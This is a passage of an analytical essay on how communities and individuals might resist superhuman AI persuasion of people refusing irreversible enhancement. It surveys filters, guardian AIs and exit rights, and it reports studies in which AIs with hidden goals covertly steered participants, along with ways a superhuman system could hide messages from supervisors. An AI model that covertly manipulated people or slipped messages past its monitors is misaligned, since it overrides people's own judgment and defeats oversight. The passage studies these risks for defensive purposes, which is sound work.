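Someone could avoid the circularity by asking whether a different selection of true statements would have led Mara to say no. That is a good question, but it comes from the theory of consent, and infiltration has no bearing on it. Lakin helps explain why in the dialogue with davidad, suggesting that other people are sovereign from our point of view only while we lack information about what is inside them. If someone could scan and simulate a person in enough detail, the idea of a boundary would stop making sense. An AI that can foresee Mara's reply to every possible message is close to that position, even if it has never scanned her brain.

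The other way to break the circle is to ask Mara's permission before the AI sends its first message. She would have to know that the AI intended to change her mind and that 99 in 100 people like her ended up agreeing. If she wanted to remain unenhanced, she would have good reason to decline the conversation. If she went ahead, a surgeon could learn more about what she wanted from that decision than from her yes three weeks later, because she made it before the AI had said anything to her.

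## Filtering the messages that reach a refuser

If Mara declines to talk to the AI, its arguments could still reach her through a letter, a leaflet at the clinic or a chat with a friendly stranger online, so she needs some way to keep them out. A filter is any rule or system that determines which messages reach a person or community. Strict filters block good influence along with bad, while loose ones leave most of the judging to her.

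### Silence, rations and approved texts

The strictest proposal blocks every message from systems more capable than people. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, davidad suggests how this might work for a superhuman AI that acts on its own. AI supervisors of roughly human ability, isolated from the outside world, would review each action the AI proposes and reject any that they could read as a message with any real content. This would still let the AI run a power station, but not write to Mara.

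This approach is attractive because the supervisors never have to tell an honest argument from a manipulative one. But they must notice every message, and a superhuman system might hide one in something that looks meaningless to them. It could also influence Mara without sending a message, for instance by buying the valley's clinic. Stricter supervisors would soon block too much, since people could learn something about life on the other side just by seeing a new hospital from the valley.

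The ban would also deprive Mara of information she needs. If only superhuman systems understand the operation well, she would have to learn about its risks from people who don't, some of whom may have been talking to the AI. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, points out that complete protection would mean avoiding other humans too, because any of them could be a mouthpiece for an AI. He thinks such isolation would greatly harm a person's moral development.

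A milder rule would let the AI write to Mara, but only briefly and rarely. Limits on length and speed removed the AI's lead over coached debaters in the experiment described earlier, but they don't limit how well an AI chooses its words. Suppose the effects of short letters about enhancement on Mara's opinion are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two points. An AI that can foresee each letter's effect and sends the best of a thousand drafts would shift her opinion by about 6.5 points, and the best of a million drafts would shift it by nearly 10. The same limits could also prevent an honest surgeon from explaining a complicated operation properly.

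A fixed text would prevent senders from choosing among drafts. A panel of refusers and enhanced people could write one account of enhancement, and everyone who asked would get the same words. Nobody could adapt the account to Mara's fear of dying, and people in the valley could test it on a few volunteers before distributing it. But Mara couldn't ask it about her own heart condition, and it would go out of date. The account might also be very persuasive, as the one-sided information cards in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues were, and whoever controlled the panel could influence everyone in the valley at once.

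It isn't clear how much protection comes from preventing messages from being tailored to the refuser. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) gave an AI with a hidden goal some people's personality scores and their answers to questions about their experience with chatbots, programming and investing. This made no significant difference to how often the AI achieved its goal. However, those profiles contained much less than an AI could learn about Mara in three weeks.

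### A guardian that reads messages first

Mara could instead have her own AI read her messages before she does. The writer Gwern has a great-aunt who received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself with the phone and had her daughter screen everything. Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026) argues that most people will soon be in the great-aunt's position, and proposes giving each person a language model that emulates their values and screens all their messages. The model would keep learning from its user's writing and corrections, and ask the user when it was unsure. Because it would serve only one person, it would also be harder to hijack than an ordinary chatbot, which may take instructions from almost any text it reads.

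Suppose Mara's guardian learns continually from her corrections. If the neighbours' AI persuades her in a conversation that the guardian misses, the guardian will learn her new views from her next corrections and stop objecting. A copy frozen on the day she refused would keep objecting, but it would object just as firmly if she changed her mind on her own.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), by Sourbut, Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Hadshar, describes a gentler guardian that would sit on top of a person's mail, chat and phone. It would look for signs that she was tired, in a hurry, or about to do something risky or contrary to her stated values. Depending on how serious the problem seemed, it could do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a question, give a detailed warning or, if she had allowed it, alert someone she trusts. *Design Sketches* considers such a guardian feasible but says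 it would need to be very reliable, because people won't put up with frequent false alarms.

This guardian would aim for decisions that its user will endorse later. That is sensible for angry emails but dangerous here, because if enhancement makes nearly everyone glad to be enhanced, a guardian that predicted this would encourage Mara to say yes. For irreversible changes to a person's mind, the guardian would have to rely on what that person endorses beforehand.

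### Whether a defender can keep up

Any guardian that judges messages has to recognise manipulation by a system that may be extremely good at hiding it. In the comments on a story by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how AI could go wrong, he and Wei Dai debated whether this is possible. Wei Dai asked how people in the story would avoid manipulative messages without retreating into a bubble of trusted people and AIs.

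Christiano expects people to ignore most strangers, as many already do with email, and to use automated systems to identify a message's intended effect before deciding whether to read it. Senders would usually have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so an attack would cost them something even if the victim discovered it only afterwards.

Christiano's main argument is that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. An attacker who generates many messages and picks the most effective must be able to predict what each will do to the reader. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn the reader. Christiano compares the problem to computer security and doesn't think it is especially hard in principle, though it may still be too hard for our civilisation.

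Wei Dai then described a harder attack. Someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, to get him to believe some moral theory and spread it to his friends, with as little chance of detection as possible. Each message would look like ordinary conversation. Wei Dai asked how Christiano's filter would assess any of them.

A filter could model what an uncompromised Wei Dai might say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds, so the filter would also need a model of how they do so naturally. Before saying anything unexpected, Wei Dai might get a warning that Christiano's filter would flag it. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. If the filters' models were wrong at the start, the errors could become permanent, because nobody could tell a sincere proposal to improve the models from another attack.

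Christiano had a different approach in mind, a filter that judges a message by its effects rather than by its apparent sender. The filter would estimate how far the message moves someone away from idealized deliberation, roughly the thinking they would do under ideal conditions. Suppose X is the judgment Mara would reach this way, X′ is the judgment she actually reaches, and X″ is her guardian's best estimate of X after seeing X′. If the guardian knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way a message will push X″. The guardian accounts for both Mara's new opinion and the fact that the attacker chose to send the message. If it could foresee that its estimate would rise, it should have raised the estimate already.

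This result protects the guardian's estimate, X″, but not Mara's own judgment. That may be enough when an AI is acting on someone's behalf, but a surgeon needs consent from Mara herself. Even if the guardian correctly concluded that her yes shows nothing about what she would want on reflection, she could keep saying yes and mean it. To protect her, the guardian would have to intervene before she read the message.

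Christiano concedes that nobody has defined the idealized process and that attackers may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. Wei Dai argues that in a philosophical conversation, the person and the guardian may both be unable to detect an error unless somebody has worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

Christiano's reply concerns an attacker who thinks of several natural remarks and always makes the one that best supports a chosen conclusion. The defender can't see the discarded remarks, but might notice a pattern. As an invented example, suppose half of all honest remarks about enhancement favour it, and the attacker thinks of four at a time and uses a favourable one whenever it can. Fifteen in 16 of its remarks will then be favourable. The chance of ten favourable remarks in a row is about 52 percent with this attacker and 0.1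 percent with an honest speaker, so the defender would soon notice the pattern.

But the guardian has to know that honest remarks divide evenly for and against enhancement. If the truth strongly supports enhancement, an honest speaker might also make favourable remarks 15 times in 16, and the guardian couldn't tell the two conversations apart. Christiano accepts this limitation but thinks it arises only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and you and your AI don't, or when you have some other reason to defer to them. Enhancement fits that description rather well, because only enhanced people know what it is like.

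Christiano would postpone most moral deliberation until the dangerous period is over, and meanwhile have AIs refuse to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. But people may keep arguing online instead of waiting. Mara could postpone her decision if she is healthy, but a refuser with a fatal illness could not. Christiano's argument seems convincing for lies and threats, which a guardian can expose or help someone resist. Wei Dai's doubts are more serious for a question like Mara's, where people partly disagree about what would count as an error.

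In an earlier post, Wei Dai gives two more reasons to expect attackers to have the advantage. A developer can easily train a persuader by checking whether listeners have adopted the desired view. Training a defender is much harder, because someone first has to say which messages are manipulation and which are useful information. People with simple values also have an advantage over people whose values are complex and uncertain, both in manipulating others and in protecting themselves. If a refuser cares only about never being enhanced, her guardian can delete every message on the subject. But if she wants to hear a good argument if there is one, the guardian has to tell good arguments from bad ones. Filters therefore work best for people who have closed their minds, and relying on filters might encourage others to close theirs.

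### What warnings have achieved

The loosest filters let every message through and add a comment. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes rhetoric highlighting, a tool that would flag sentences that are persuasive but misleading. Two experiments from 2026 tested warnings in live conversations with an AI that had a hidden goal.

Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant use, which business strategy to present and where to invest. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer participants, for example towards a fund with high broker fees. Some also had a warden, a weaker AI that read the conversation and could send them private advice but couldn't block anything.

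In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI for advice on a topic they were unsure about, while the AI secretly promoted a harmful view. After its third reply, about half began to see labels naming the kind of pressure it was using. These participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it.

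| | Warden | DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the warnings | A separate AI reading the conversation | The persuader's own plan |
| Measure | Decisions that went the persuader's way | Average movement towards its view, on a 100-point scale |
| Without warnings | 65.4% | 15.3 points |
| With warnings | 30.4% | 3.3 points |

Both tools helped a lot, but people with a warden still chose what the persuader wanted three times in ten. That is far too many if the decision is irreversible. The warden was least effective in the hiring task, where its effect could have been due to chance.

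The DISARM result is closer to an upper limit on what labels can do, because the labels came from notes the researchers made the persuader write about its tactic and incentive before each reply. No hostile persuader would provide such notes. When the researchers had another AI label 100 replies from the text alone, its agreement with two human readers was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human readers' agreement with each other was only 0.35 to 0.49. The experiment also included no honest AI, so it can't show whether such labels would make people equally suspicious of good advice.

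Even among people who saw the labels, about 40 percent of messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the AI's motives. Smith and colleagues worry about creating a "protective honeypot", an interface whose warnings reassure people that it is safe to continue when they would do better to leave. Participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study couldn't measure whether warnings helped them leave. A warning for Mara should come with an easy way to end the conversation.

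Spotting manipulative tactics may also be the wrong goal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a classification of manipulation, and data from 1,035 people who asked an AI for everyday advice. The AI had a harmful hidden aim, a well-meaning hidden aim or none, depending on the group. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

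The researchers then applied several existing methods for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion to the transcripts. The only score reliably related to how far people's beliefs had moved was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a weak correlation of 0.14.

Four language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final belief from the transcript and the starting belief. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points, and guessing the average change every time would have given an error of about 22. The models did worst when the AI had tailored its advice to the person and had a well-meaning hidden aim. A guardian like these would therefore be least accurate if Mara's AI knew her closely and wished her well.

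These results complicate Christiano's argument. GPT-4o changed many people's beliefs in the study but was poor at predicting those changes from the transcripts. A persuader can evidently be effective without making predictions that a defender could copy. Training on which conversations succeed might make it far more effective, yet still unable to explain why a particular message works. A defender could train on the same conversations if it had them, but the persuader's owner has little reason to share them.

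### When the filter does the steering

If recognising superhuman manipulation takes as much skill as producing it, a guardian that can protect Mara can also manipulate her. She would then need a second guardian to watch the first, and so on. Forethought's 2026 sketch calls tools that constrain or manipulate their users' choices "fallen angels". Mara would struggle to notice that her guardian had become one, because it would control much of what she knew about the outside world.

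A filter can steer people even if nobody intends it to. In the warden experiment, honest AI advisers got people to the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often when a warden was present. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's worries about the worst case and treated the honest adviser's focus on expected returns as possibly manipulative. A warden like this could talk a refuser out of a change of mind she had reached for good reasons.

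The chain of guardians could end quickly if a weak filter were good enough, because a filter no more persuasive than a sensible friend poses little threat. In simulations with AI systems playing the listeners, Wachowiak and colleagues found that even wardens much weaker than the persuader cut its success rate by an average of 21.2 percentage points. But most of the tasks in the human experiment had a better answer, such as the stronger job candidate, that a weak model could check against the information provided. Mara's decision has no such answer, so a weak guardian would have less basis for judging the messages.

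One way to reduce the danger is to let each person choose their own filter. Forethought suggests tests that would let people compare how reliably AI systems avoid bias and manipulation. Gwern suggests making the guardian so similar to its user that their aims hardly differ. If people choose for themselves, neither the valley nor its neighbours can decide what everyone hears, but Mara might pick a guardian that flatters her, and a close copy of her might fall for the same arguments. She would also need to choose before the persuader reached her, because the persuader could otherwise influence her choice.

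Using several independent filters would make it harder for any one filter to steer Mara. Three filters might each miss 30 percent of manipulative messages and wrongly block 10 percent of honest ones. If any one of them can block a message, only 2.7 percent of the manipulative messages get through, but Mara loses 27 percent of the honest ones. Requiring two of the three to agree cuts the loss of honest messages to about 3 percent but lets through almost 22 percent of the manipulative ones. These figures assume that the filters make unrelated mistakes. In image recognition, pictures made to fool one neural network often fool others with different designs, so three filters built on similar models may all miss the same message. If they always missed the same messages, 30 percent of the manipulative ones would get through.

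A filter could also be allowed to block messages but not to argue. It could never frighten or flatter Mara, but it could still choose what she hears. By letting through only the true points in favour of enhancement, it could mislead her as badly as a persuader who tells her only those points. The warden, by contrast, can argue but can't hide anything, so Mara could always compare its advice with the original message.

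The safest combination might be a filter that can only end a whole conversation, without choosing which parts she sees. It would make one decision per conversation, which leaves little room for subtle steering, and a person she trusts could check a record of the conversations it ended. It would sometimes cut off an honest speaker, and it would still bias her if it cut off everyone on one side, but those errors would be much easier to notice than a slight slant in hundreds of messages. A refuser facing a very capable persuader seems better off with a crude filter she chose in advance than with a clever one that explains everything to her.

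### Persuasion that arrives through friends

An AI can bypass the guardian on Mara's phone by first persuading her sister, who will repeat its arguments to Mara in person, sincerely and in her own words. Christiano doesn't think people should trust a speaker just for being human, since anyone may have an AI adviser.

The sister might also pass her new views on to others. Suppose the AI persuades ten people in the valley, and each person persuaded then persuades 0.5 others on average. The total levels off at 20. If the average is 0.9, the total is 100, and if it is above one, the change could spread through most of the valley. An AI that coached its converts might only need to make them slightly more convincing to raise the average above one. How well Mara's filter protects her therefore depends partly on how many of her neighbours use filters too. This gives a community a reason to run filters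 over all its members, which has its own risks.

Mara's guardian could treat her sister's change of mind as a sign of manipulation and block the sister's messages or advise Mara to avoid her. This would be cruel if the sister had simply thought it over. It would also isolate Mara from the people who know her best, when she may badly need their judgment. Talking with a sister, even one who was recently persuaded, is normally compatible with valid consent.

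Telling Mara where the arguments came from would be less drastic. Forethought proposes provenance tracing, which would let anyone who sees a claim look up its origin. Applied to people, it might show that the sister had talked to the neighbours' AI six times that month and that the AI had suggested she visit. Nobody would need to judge her arguments or her sincerity. She would lose some privacy, and a few people might dismiss whatever she said from then on. But Mara could ask her what the AI had said and whether the visit had been her own idea.

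## Contact and exit rules between communities

A community that filters messages for all its members can protect Mara from arguments that reach her through her sister, but it can also keep her from learning that she would be happier elsewhere. Designers of meta-utopias usually address this danger with an exit right, which is a right to leave a community together with the means to do so. Staying when free to leave is weaker evidence of consent than it seems, because a persuader can influence people's wish to stay as easily as their wish to leave.

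### Nozick's framework

*A Framework for Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) starts with a thought experiment in which you can imagine any world, including its inhabitants, and it comes into existence. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can stay with you or leave for worlds they imagine themselves. A world is stable if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. A world where you rule as an exploitative monarch would not be stable, because your subjects would all leave.

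Nozick notices that you could get around the right to leave by imagining subjects who want above all to live in your world, even as abject slaves. He therefore forbids you to describe people in a way that logically implies this wish, or to give them a past that you know will cause it, such as a childhood designed according to some theory of conditioning. Effects you don't know about are allowed, because you can't exploit them.

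This rule would suit Mara's case well, because the better a persuader can predict people, the more tightly the rule restricts it. A human missionary who visits the valley doesn't know who will be persuaded. If an AI predicts that a certain conversation will make Mara want to leave, and then has that conversation with her, it is knowingly causing her to want to leave.

However, Nozick applies the rule only to imaginary worlds. In the real world, he wants a central authority that stops communities from invading one another, settles their disputes and enforces each person's right to leave. This authority would restrain "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one kind of community, but not "missionary" utopians, who only want to convince everyone. An enhanced community whose AI convinces 99 people in 100 counts as missionary, so the authority would not restrain it, even though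 nearly everyone would end up in one kind of community.

Nozick also rules out imposing waiting periods or compulsory information on people who want to join a new community, if the aim is to make up for supposed flaws in how they decide. But people may bind themselves. He thinks a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, and would also let him commit never to do so. Mara could therefore have agreed with the valley, years before she met the AI, that nobody may enhance her until a year after she asks for it. The valley could also restrict what its members read, if they had joined on those terms.

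Children never agreed to any terms for joining their community. Nozick says someone must make sure they know about other ways of life. He recognizes that parents may object to their hearing about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away, and he leaves the problem open.

Bader argues in *The framework for utopia* that staying in a community shows that it suits people only if they stay because they can think of nothing better, and not because leaving is too hard or someone is coercing them. Their preferences must also stay fixed during the comparison, since those preferences are the standard for judging which community is best. A persuader changes that standard, so even if everyone in a valley moved to an enhanced community next door and was delighted, that wouldn't show that the enhanced community was better for them by their original preferences.

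### Archipelago and the right to a ticket out

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), Scott Alexander imagines a chain of empty islands where any large enough group can found a colony with its own rules. A central government called UniGov prevents wars between the colonies. It also bans "memetic contamination", so each colony decides how much outside information it receives and nobody may force more on it. Under this rule, if the valley wanted no contact with persuasive AI, its neighbours would have to keep theirs away.

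UniGov deals with pressure from inside a community by guaranteeing that members can leave. Anyone can get a free ticket at one of its embassies to travel to another community the next day. If a city tries to stop someone from leaving, UniGov burns it down. Every child also takes a UniGov class about the other communities and how to reach them. The first place on the class's list is always the capital, which admits everyone and is meant as a neutral option.

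The class is a weak point. *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star Codex* asks who would teach it, who would decide the curriculum and what would keep UniGov in check. Those questions matter more if AI can do the teaching. A tutor that spoke to every child in every community, and that no community could refuse, would be ideally placed to persuade everyone of the same thing. A fixed text that every community could inspect would be safer.

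The embassy's speed is also a problem in Mara's case. A next-day ticket is right for a girl whose family is threatening her, but performing an irreversible operation that quickly would be reckless. Her consent to move and her consent to the operation need different rules. She could leave the valley at once and live unenhanced in the capital while someone examined her consent to the operation. If the valley promised to take her back, the move would commit her to very little.

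Alexander himself doubts that a right to leave changes much. Americans can choose among fifty states with quite different laws, and many say they would prefer Canada's policies, yet hardly anyone moves for political reasons. They stay because of their homes, jobs, friends and families. The fact that few people leave a community is therefore weak evidence that they like how it is run.

### ELYSIUM and the mind designed to say yes

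*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) goes further and gives each person a separate utopia. An AI Advocate represents each person based on their extrapolated preferences, and people can pool their resources if they want to live together. Baseline rules forbid unwanted torture and using one utopia as a weapon against someone in another. In the comments, Roko adds a "cosmic block", which would let a person hide information about herself from some or all other utopias, except the results of a few fixed tests, such as whether torture is happening in hers.

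This protects Mara from outsiders better than anything Nozick or Alexander offers, because a persuader that doesn't know she exists can't study her or write to her. It doesn't protect her from her own Advocate. If the Advocate estimates that a wiser Mara would want to be enhanced, it has a reason to treat her refusal as a mistake.

The block also does little for anyone an Advocate creates inside a utopia. In the same discussion, Cederborg gives another example with Bob and Steve, in which Bob would prefer that nobody suffered but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics such as Steve. The rules require any newly created mind to consent enthusiastically to being created, and they forbid anyone to torture it. Bob's Advocate therefore designs OldSteve, a version of what Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve thinks he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents gladly.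 He then suffers horribly because of how his own mind works, though nobody tortures him. Steve would be horrified, because he regards OldSteve as in some sense himself.

OldSteve's consent is sincere and he isn't missing any information. But the Advocate searched through possible minds for one that would agree, so OldSteve's agreement was certain before he existed. Nozick's rule against knowingly causing a wish would exclude him.

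Roko replies that the block might have to delete Steve from Bob's memory. Cederborg answers that it would then also have to delete every conversation about Steve, and that a clever AI could probably still find Steve from the traces he had left in other people's lives. Roko accepts that there is no neat boundary between acceptable and unacceptable cases, and suggests informed consent as the best available boundary, perhaps with tests of how much of a being's life is miserable. Informed consent wouldn't help OldSteve, although a test for misery might.

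A persuader who changes Mara over three weeks may also end up with a person made to agree. But Mara existed beforehand and had refused for ten years, so there is a record of what she wanted before anyone tried to change it.

People could use another of Roko's suggestions directly against refusers. It would let anyone stop a computation in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as the computation uses. Cederborg points out that ten people with modest needs could destroy nine others this way without losing anything they cared about. They could also threaten people one at a time, demanding that each change how she lives. Roko would ban such threats, but Cederborg thinks a ban would fail against people who are content to destroy others without threatening them first.

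### Integrity, permeability and the symmetry problem

Ramsahoye compares whole systems of communities using two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community preserves its way of life as it raises children and takes in newcomers. Permeability is how easily people and information cross its boundary. The extremes of these two variables combine to produce four outcomes.

| | Low permeability | High permeability |
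|---|---|---|
| High integrity | Enclosure: each community keeps its culture, but nobody can leave and no new ideas get in | Meta-utopia: people and ideas move freely, and communities stay different |
| Low integrity | Collapse: communities lose their cultures, and nothing arrives from outside to revive them | Takeover: one culture spreads until it has replaced the others |

Takeover could happen in several ways. A set of ideas might spread because it is good at spreading, without anyone intending it. A state that won the race to build advanced AI might first impose its culture by force, and later generations would then grow up wanting it. Or everyone might sincerely adopt the same vision of a good society and lose whatever the other visions had to offer.

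A community that lowers its permeability to defend itself faces Aaron Aggarwal's symmetry problem: the barriers that keep other cultures out also keep members in and stop the community from discovering its mistakes. No one has to plan this enclosure, because if open communities keep losing members, the ones that survive will be those that closed themselves off. Aggarwal sees a single trade-off between takeover and enclosure, which only selective defence could avoid.

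The valley example, with its invented numbers, shows why. As before, 400 of the 4,000 residents would want enhancement on reflection. The AI persuades 99 percent of all residents, while a human visitor persuades 80 percent of those 400 and 5 percent of the other 3,600. Suppose everyone who says yes leaves.

| Contact rule | People who leave but would not have wanted to | People who stay but would have wanted to leave |
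|---|---|---|
| The AI may talk to everyone | 3,564 | 4 |
| The AI may talk to one resident in 20 | 178 | 380 |
| Only human visitors may talk to residents | 180 | 80 |
| Nobody may talk to residents | 0 | 400 |

Rationing contact with the AI reduces the number of people it wrongly persuades to leave, but it also leaves behind nearly everyone who had good reason to go. Replacing the AI with human visitors wrongly moves about as many people as rationing does, but leaves behind far fewer who had good reason to go. The amount of contact is therefore the wrong thing to adjust, at least by itself. A selective rule has to change who leaves, which it can do only if the persuaders it lets in succeed more often with people who would want to go anyway than with others.

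Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because a human visitor may be repeating lines that an AI wrote. A simpler form of selection treats people and messages differently, although Ramsahoye's permeability combines them. The valley could let anyone leave at any time, and let members ask for information, while refusing unsolicited messages and recruiters. Former members who come home to visit complicate this rule. Ramsahoye warns that fear of influence carried by migrants could push communities to ban entry completely. In the valley, such a ban would force Mara to choose between leaving and being able to see her sister there again.

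Ramsahoye thinks communities can safely stay open only if defences against persuasive ideas are reliably stronger than the ideas. If they aren't, containing expansionist cultures won't be enough, and other communities would have to exclude or even eliminate them. This conclusion is alarming for a system meant to rest on voluntary cooperation, and it depends on whether persuasion or defence is stronger, which Aggarwal calls an open empirical question.

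Ramsahoye suggests that states could eventually manufacture members whose values match the community's, so that none of them would ever want to leave. This would be an even more thorough form of enclosure, though nothing would stop members from leaving. An inspector who checked only for barriers to exit would find this community freer than one that half its members were trying to leave.

### Whether staying proves consent

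The political theorist Chandran Kukathas gives the freedom to leave more weight than almost anyone else does. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains that he pictures a liberal society as a sea with many islands. Each island is an association that makes its own rules, however illiberal, and enforces them on its members. Those who won't comply leave or are expelled. The society is liberal because people may form islands and move between them. Kukathas thinks this freedom is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs whether or not they chose those beliefs freely.

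The philosopher Susan Moller Okin disagreed in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing that the members who most need to leave are often the least able to. Girls in strongly patriarchal communities may get less schooling than boys and marry young. They may also grow up with an idea of themselves that makes leaving almost unthinkable, which can keep them in the community even if nobody stops them from going.

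Kukathas (2013) notes in *Exit, freedom and gender* that the nature and scope of a right to leave depend on the group, the society outside it and the position of the person who wants to go. So the two sides agree that circumstances matter, but disagree about whether bad circumstances make a community illegitimate or just make leaving hard.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America that rejects much modern technology, are the usual test case because they seem to ask for consent explicitly. *Consenting Adults* (Mazie 2005) describes their custom of Rumspringa, or "running around", which frees young people from the church's rules at sixteen for a year or more. They can try cars, electricity, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised. Well over four in five join the church.

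This has strengths as a consent procedure. The young person has to say yes aloud, which most countries never ask of their citizens, and does so after some experience of the alternative. Someone who leaves before baptism can generally still see her family, whereas the church may shun a member who leaves afterwards.

Rumspringa's weaknesses are mostly in what happens before and around it. Amish schooling normally ends at about fourteen, which the United States Supreme Court allowed in 1972, so a sixteen-year-old is poorly prepared for most jobs outside. A year of parties also gives them little idea of what it would be like to be a nurse in Philadelphia. According to a blog post on Econlib (2010), parents closely monitor their daughters' Rumspringa, and Amish women face especially intense pressure. The post still defends their formal freedom to leave as morally significant, arguing that keeping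 them in by threatening violence would be a terrible crime, while their actual situation is objectionable but far from awful.

That defence is right that using force is wrong, but it doesn't make staying good evidence of what someone would want on reflection. If 95 percent of the young people whom Amish life suits decide to stay, and so do 90 percent of those who would do better elsewhere, then someone it suits is only about 1.06 times as likely to stay as someone it doesn't. Mara's yes to the AI was poor evidence for the same reason, though here the persuaders are parents and neighbours. Anyone who doubts that a refuser left freely should be willing to ask the same about her earlier decision to stay.

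Mazie thinks philosophers who would tolerate illiberal groups underestimate what a meaningful exit right requires, while those who would reform the groups underestimate how much intervention it would take to provide one. To give Amish teenagers a real choice of careers, for example, the state might have to keep them in ordinary schools until eighteen, and by then many would no longer be Amish in any sense their parents recognise. Mazie concludes that exit is a deeply flawed test of which groups a liberal state should accommodate.

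Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, offers a less intrusive remedy. A state would protect a narrow right to leave and add "entrance paths" that help people join the wider society, with policies aimed at adults instead of children. For the valley, the state could offer housing in the capital, some money and training for a job there, to forty-year-olds as well as teenagers. This would make leaving practical without anyone arguing for it.

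If a valley copied Rumspringa by sending its young people to live for a year beside an AI that persuades 99 in 100, hardly any would return, and we would learn no more from their choice than if they had never been allowed out. Amish teenagers don't face this danger, because the bars and car dealers of Pennsylvania make little effort to stop them from going home. The valley's young people would need to spend the year somewhere that wasn't trying to recruit them.

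### Isolated peoples and consent to relocation

Some governments already have rules about contact with people who refuse outsiders. For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials tried to win over isolated Amazonian peoples by leaving metal tools and other gifts in the forest, and epidemics often followed. The Panará numbered several hundred when an expedition contacted them in 1973, while the state was building a road through their land. Two years later, officials moved the 79 survivors to a reserve.

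In 1987 Brazil adopted a policy of no contact. Officials try to keep intruders out of an isolated group's territory and approach the group only in an emergency. India forbids anyone to go near North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have driven off most visitors and in 2018 killed an American missionary who had landed illegally. These policies treat a group's behaviour as a standing refusal of contact, since nobody can ask its members directly. They also let the group end its own isolation. In 2014, for example, several people from an isolated group walked out of the forest into a village in western Brazil, and a government medical team treated them for influenza.

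In a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued for controlled contact with isolated groups, with doctors present and a long-term commitment to care. They said that no-contact policies assume these groups can survive in the long run and would choose isolation if fully informed, and they doubted both assumptions. People may be hiding because they expect outsiders to kill or enslave them. The campaign group Survival International and others replied that contact has repeatedly killed large parts of such groups, that governments rarely keep their promises of care, and that the real threat is intruders who want the land.

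Both arguments carry over to the valley. Its residents might be refusing enhancement because of false beliefs, and correcting those beliefs might require the contact that would overwhelm the residents. But Walker and Hill could point to vaccines and quarantine, which stop a disease while letting a visitor through. These are selective defences in Aggarwal's sense, and nobody has an equivalent for persuasion. Until someone develops one, the case for letting only the refusers initiate contact is stronger in the valley than in the Amazon.

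Article 10 of the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples forbids removing indigenous peoples from their lands by force. Relocation requires their free, prior and informed consent, an agreement on fair compensation and, where possible, the option of return. UN bodies usually take "free" to mean without coercion, intimidation or manipulation, and "prior" to mean well before the activity begins. The declaration isn't a binding treaty, and governments have often ignored it.

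The option of return is the part most worth adopting. Some of the Panará went back to part of their old territory in the 1990s, about twenty years after their removal. A refuser who migrates could also have the option of return, but one who accepts irreversible enhancement could not, which is another reason to ask for consent to migration and to enhancement separately.

Article 10 protects peoples and requires their collective consent. It would stop the neighbours from moving the whole valley without the valley's agreement, but it doesn't cover the case where one member wants to leave and the others object. No majority vote in the valley could permit a surgeon to operate on someone who had refused.

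### Who controls the filter

Alexander lets the community control incoming information, while Roko's block leaves that control to the individual. One argument for community control is that persuasion spreads from person to person, so if Mara lets the AI in, she weakens her neighbours' protection. A community can also afford better filters than most individuals, and can bargain with its neighbours over what they send. Under either arrangement, someone else has to decide for young children.

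The case for individual control is that communities persuade people too. Leaders who decide what members hear can block news of a better life elsewhere as easily as they can block a recruiting campaign, and they have an interest in calling that news manipulation. Members who joined as adults may have agreed to this, as Nozick would allow, but those born in the valley did not. If Mara can't open the filter, her continued refusal is no better evidence than her yes to the AI.

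The community should probably set the default filter, with each adult able to change her own. She could make hers stricter immediately. To loosen it, she would apply to someone outside the valley who isn't recruiting, and the valley's leaders wouldn't learn that she had asked. She would get the information she requested, starting with a fixed text and perhaps conversations with people who had left, and she could leave whenever she liked. She would not be entitled to bring the AI into the valley's school or meeting hall.

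The drawback of this arrangement for the community is that its members will talk to one another, and some of what Mara learns will reach people who had asked not to hear it. The community could limit that by asking her not to raise the subject with those people, as families often do with religion. If it forbade her to speak to her sister, it would be using her closest relationships to punish her for asking a question.

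## A decision procedure that is hard to manipulate

Some members of a community will eventually say they want to be enhanced, whatever the community does about filters and visitors. If the surgeon requires only a signature on the day Mara asks, a persuader needs just one successful conversation to get it. A procedure harder to manipulate would control who may raise the question and how often, make her wait, give her her own adviser, and test her answer before anyone acts on it. Governments and hospitals already take most of these steps for other irreversible choices, though the evidence that the steps work is fairly limited.

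### Who may raise the question

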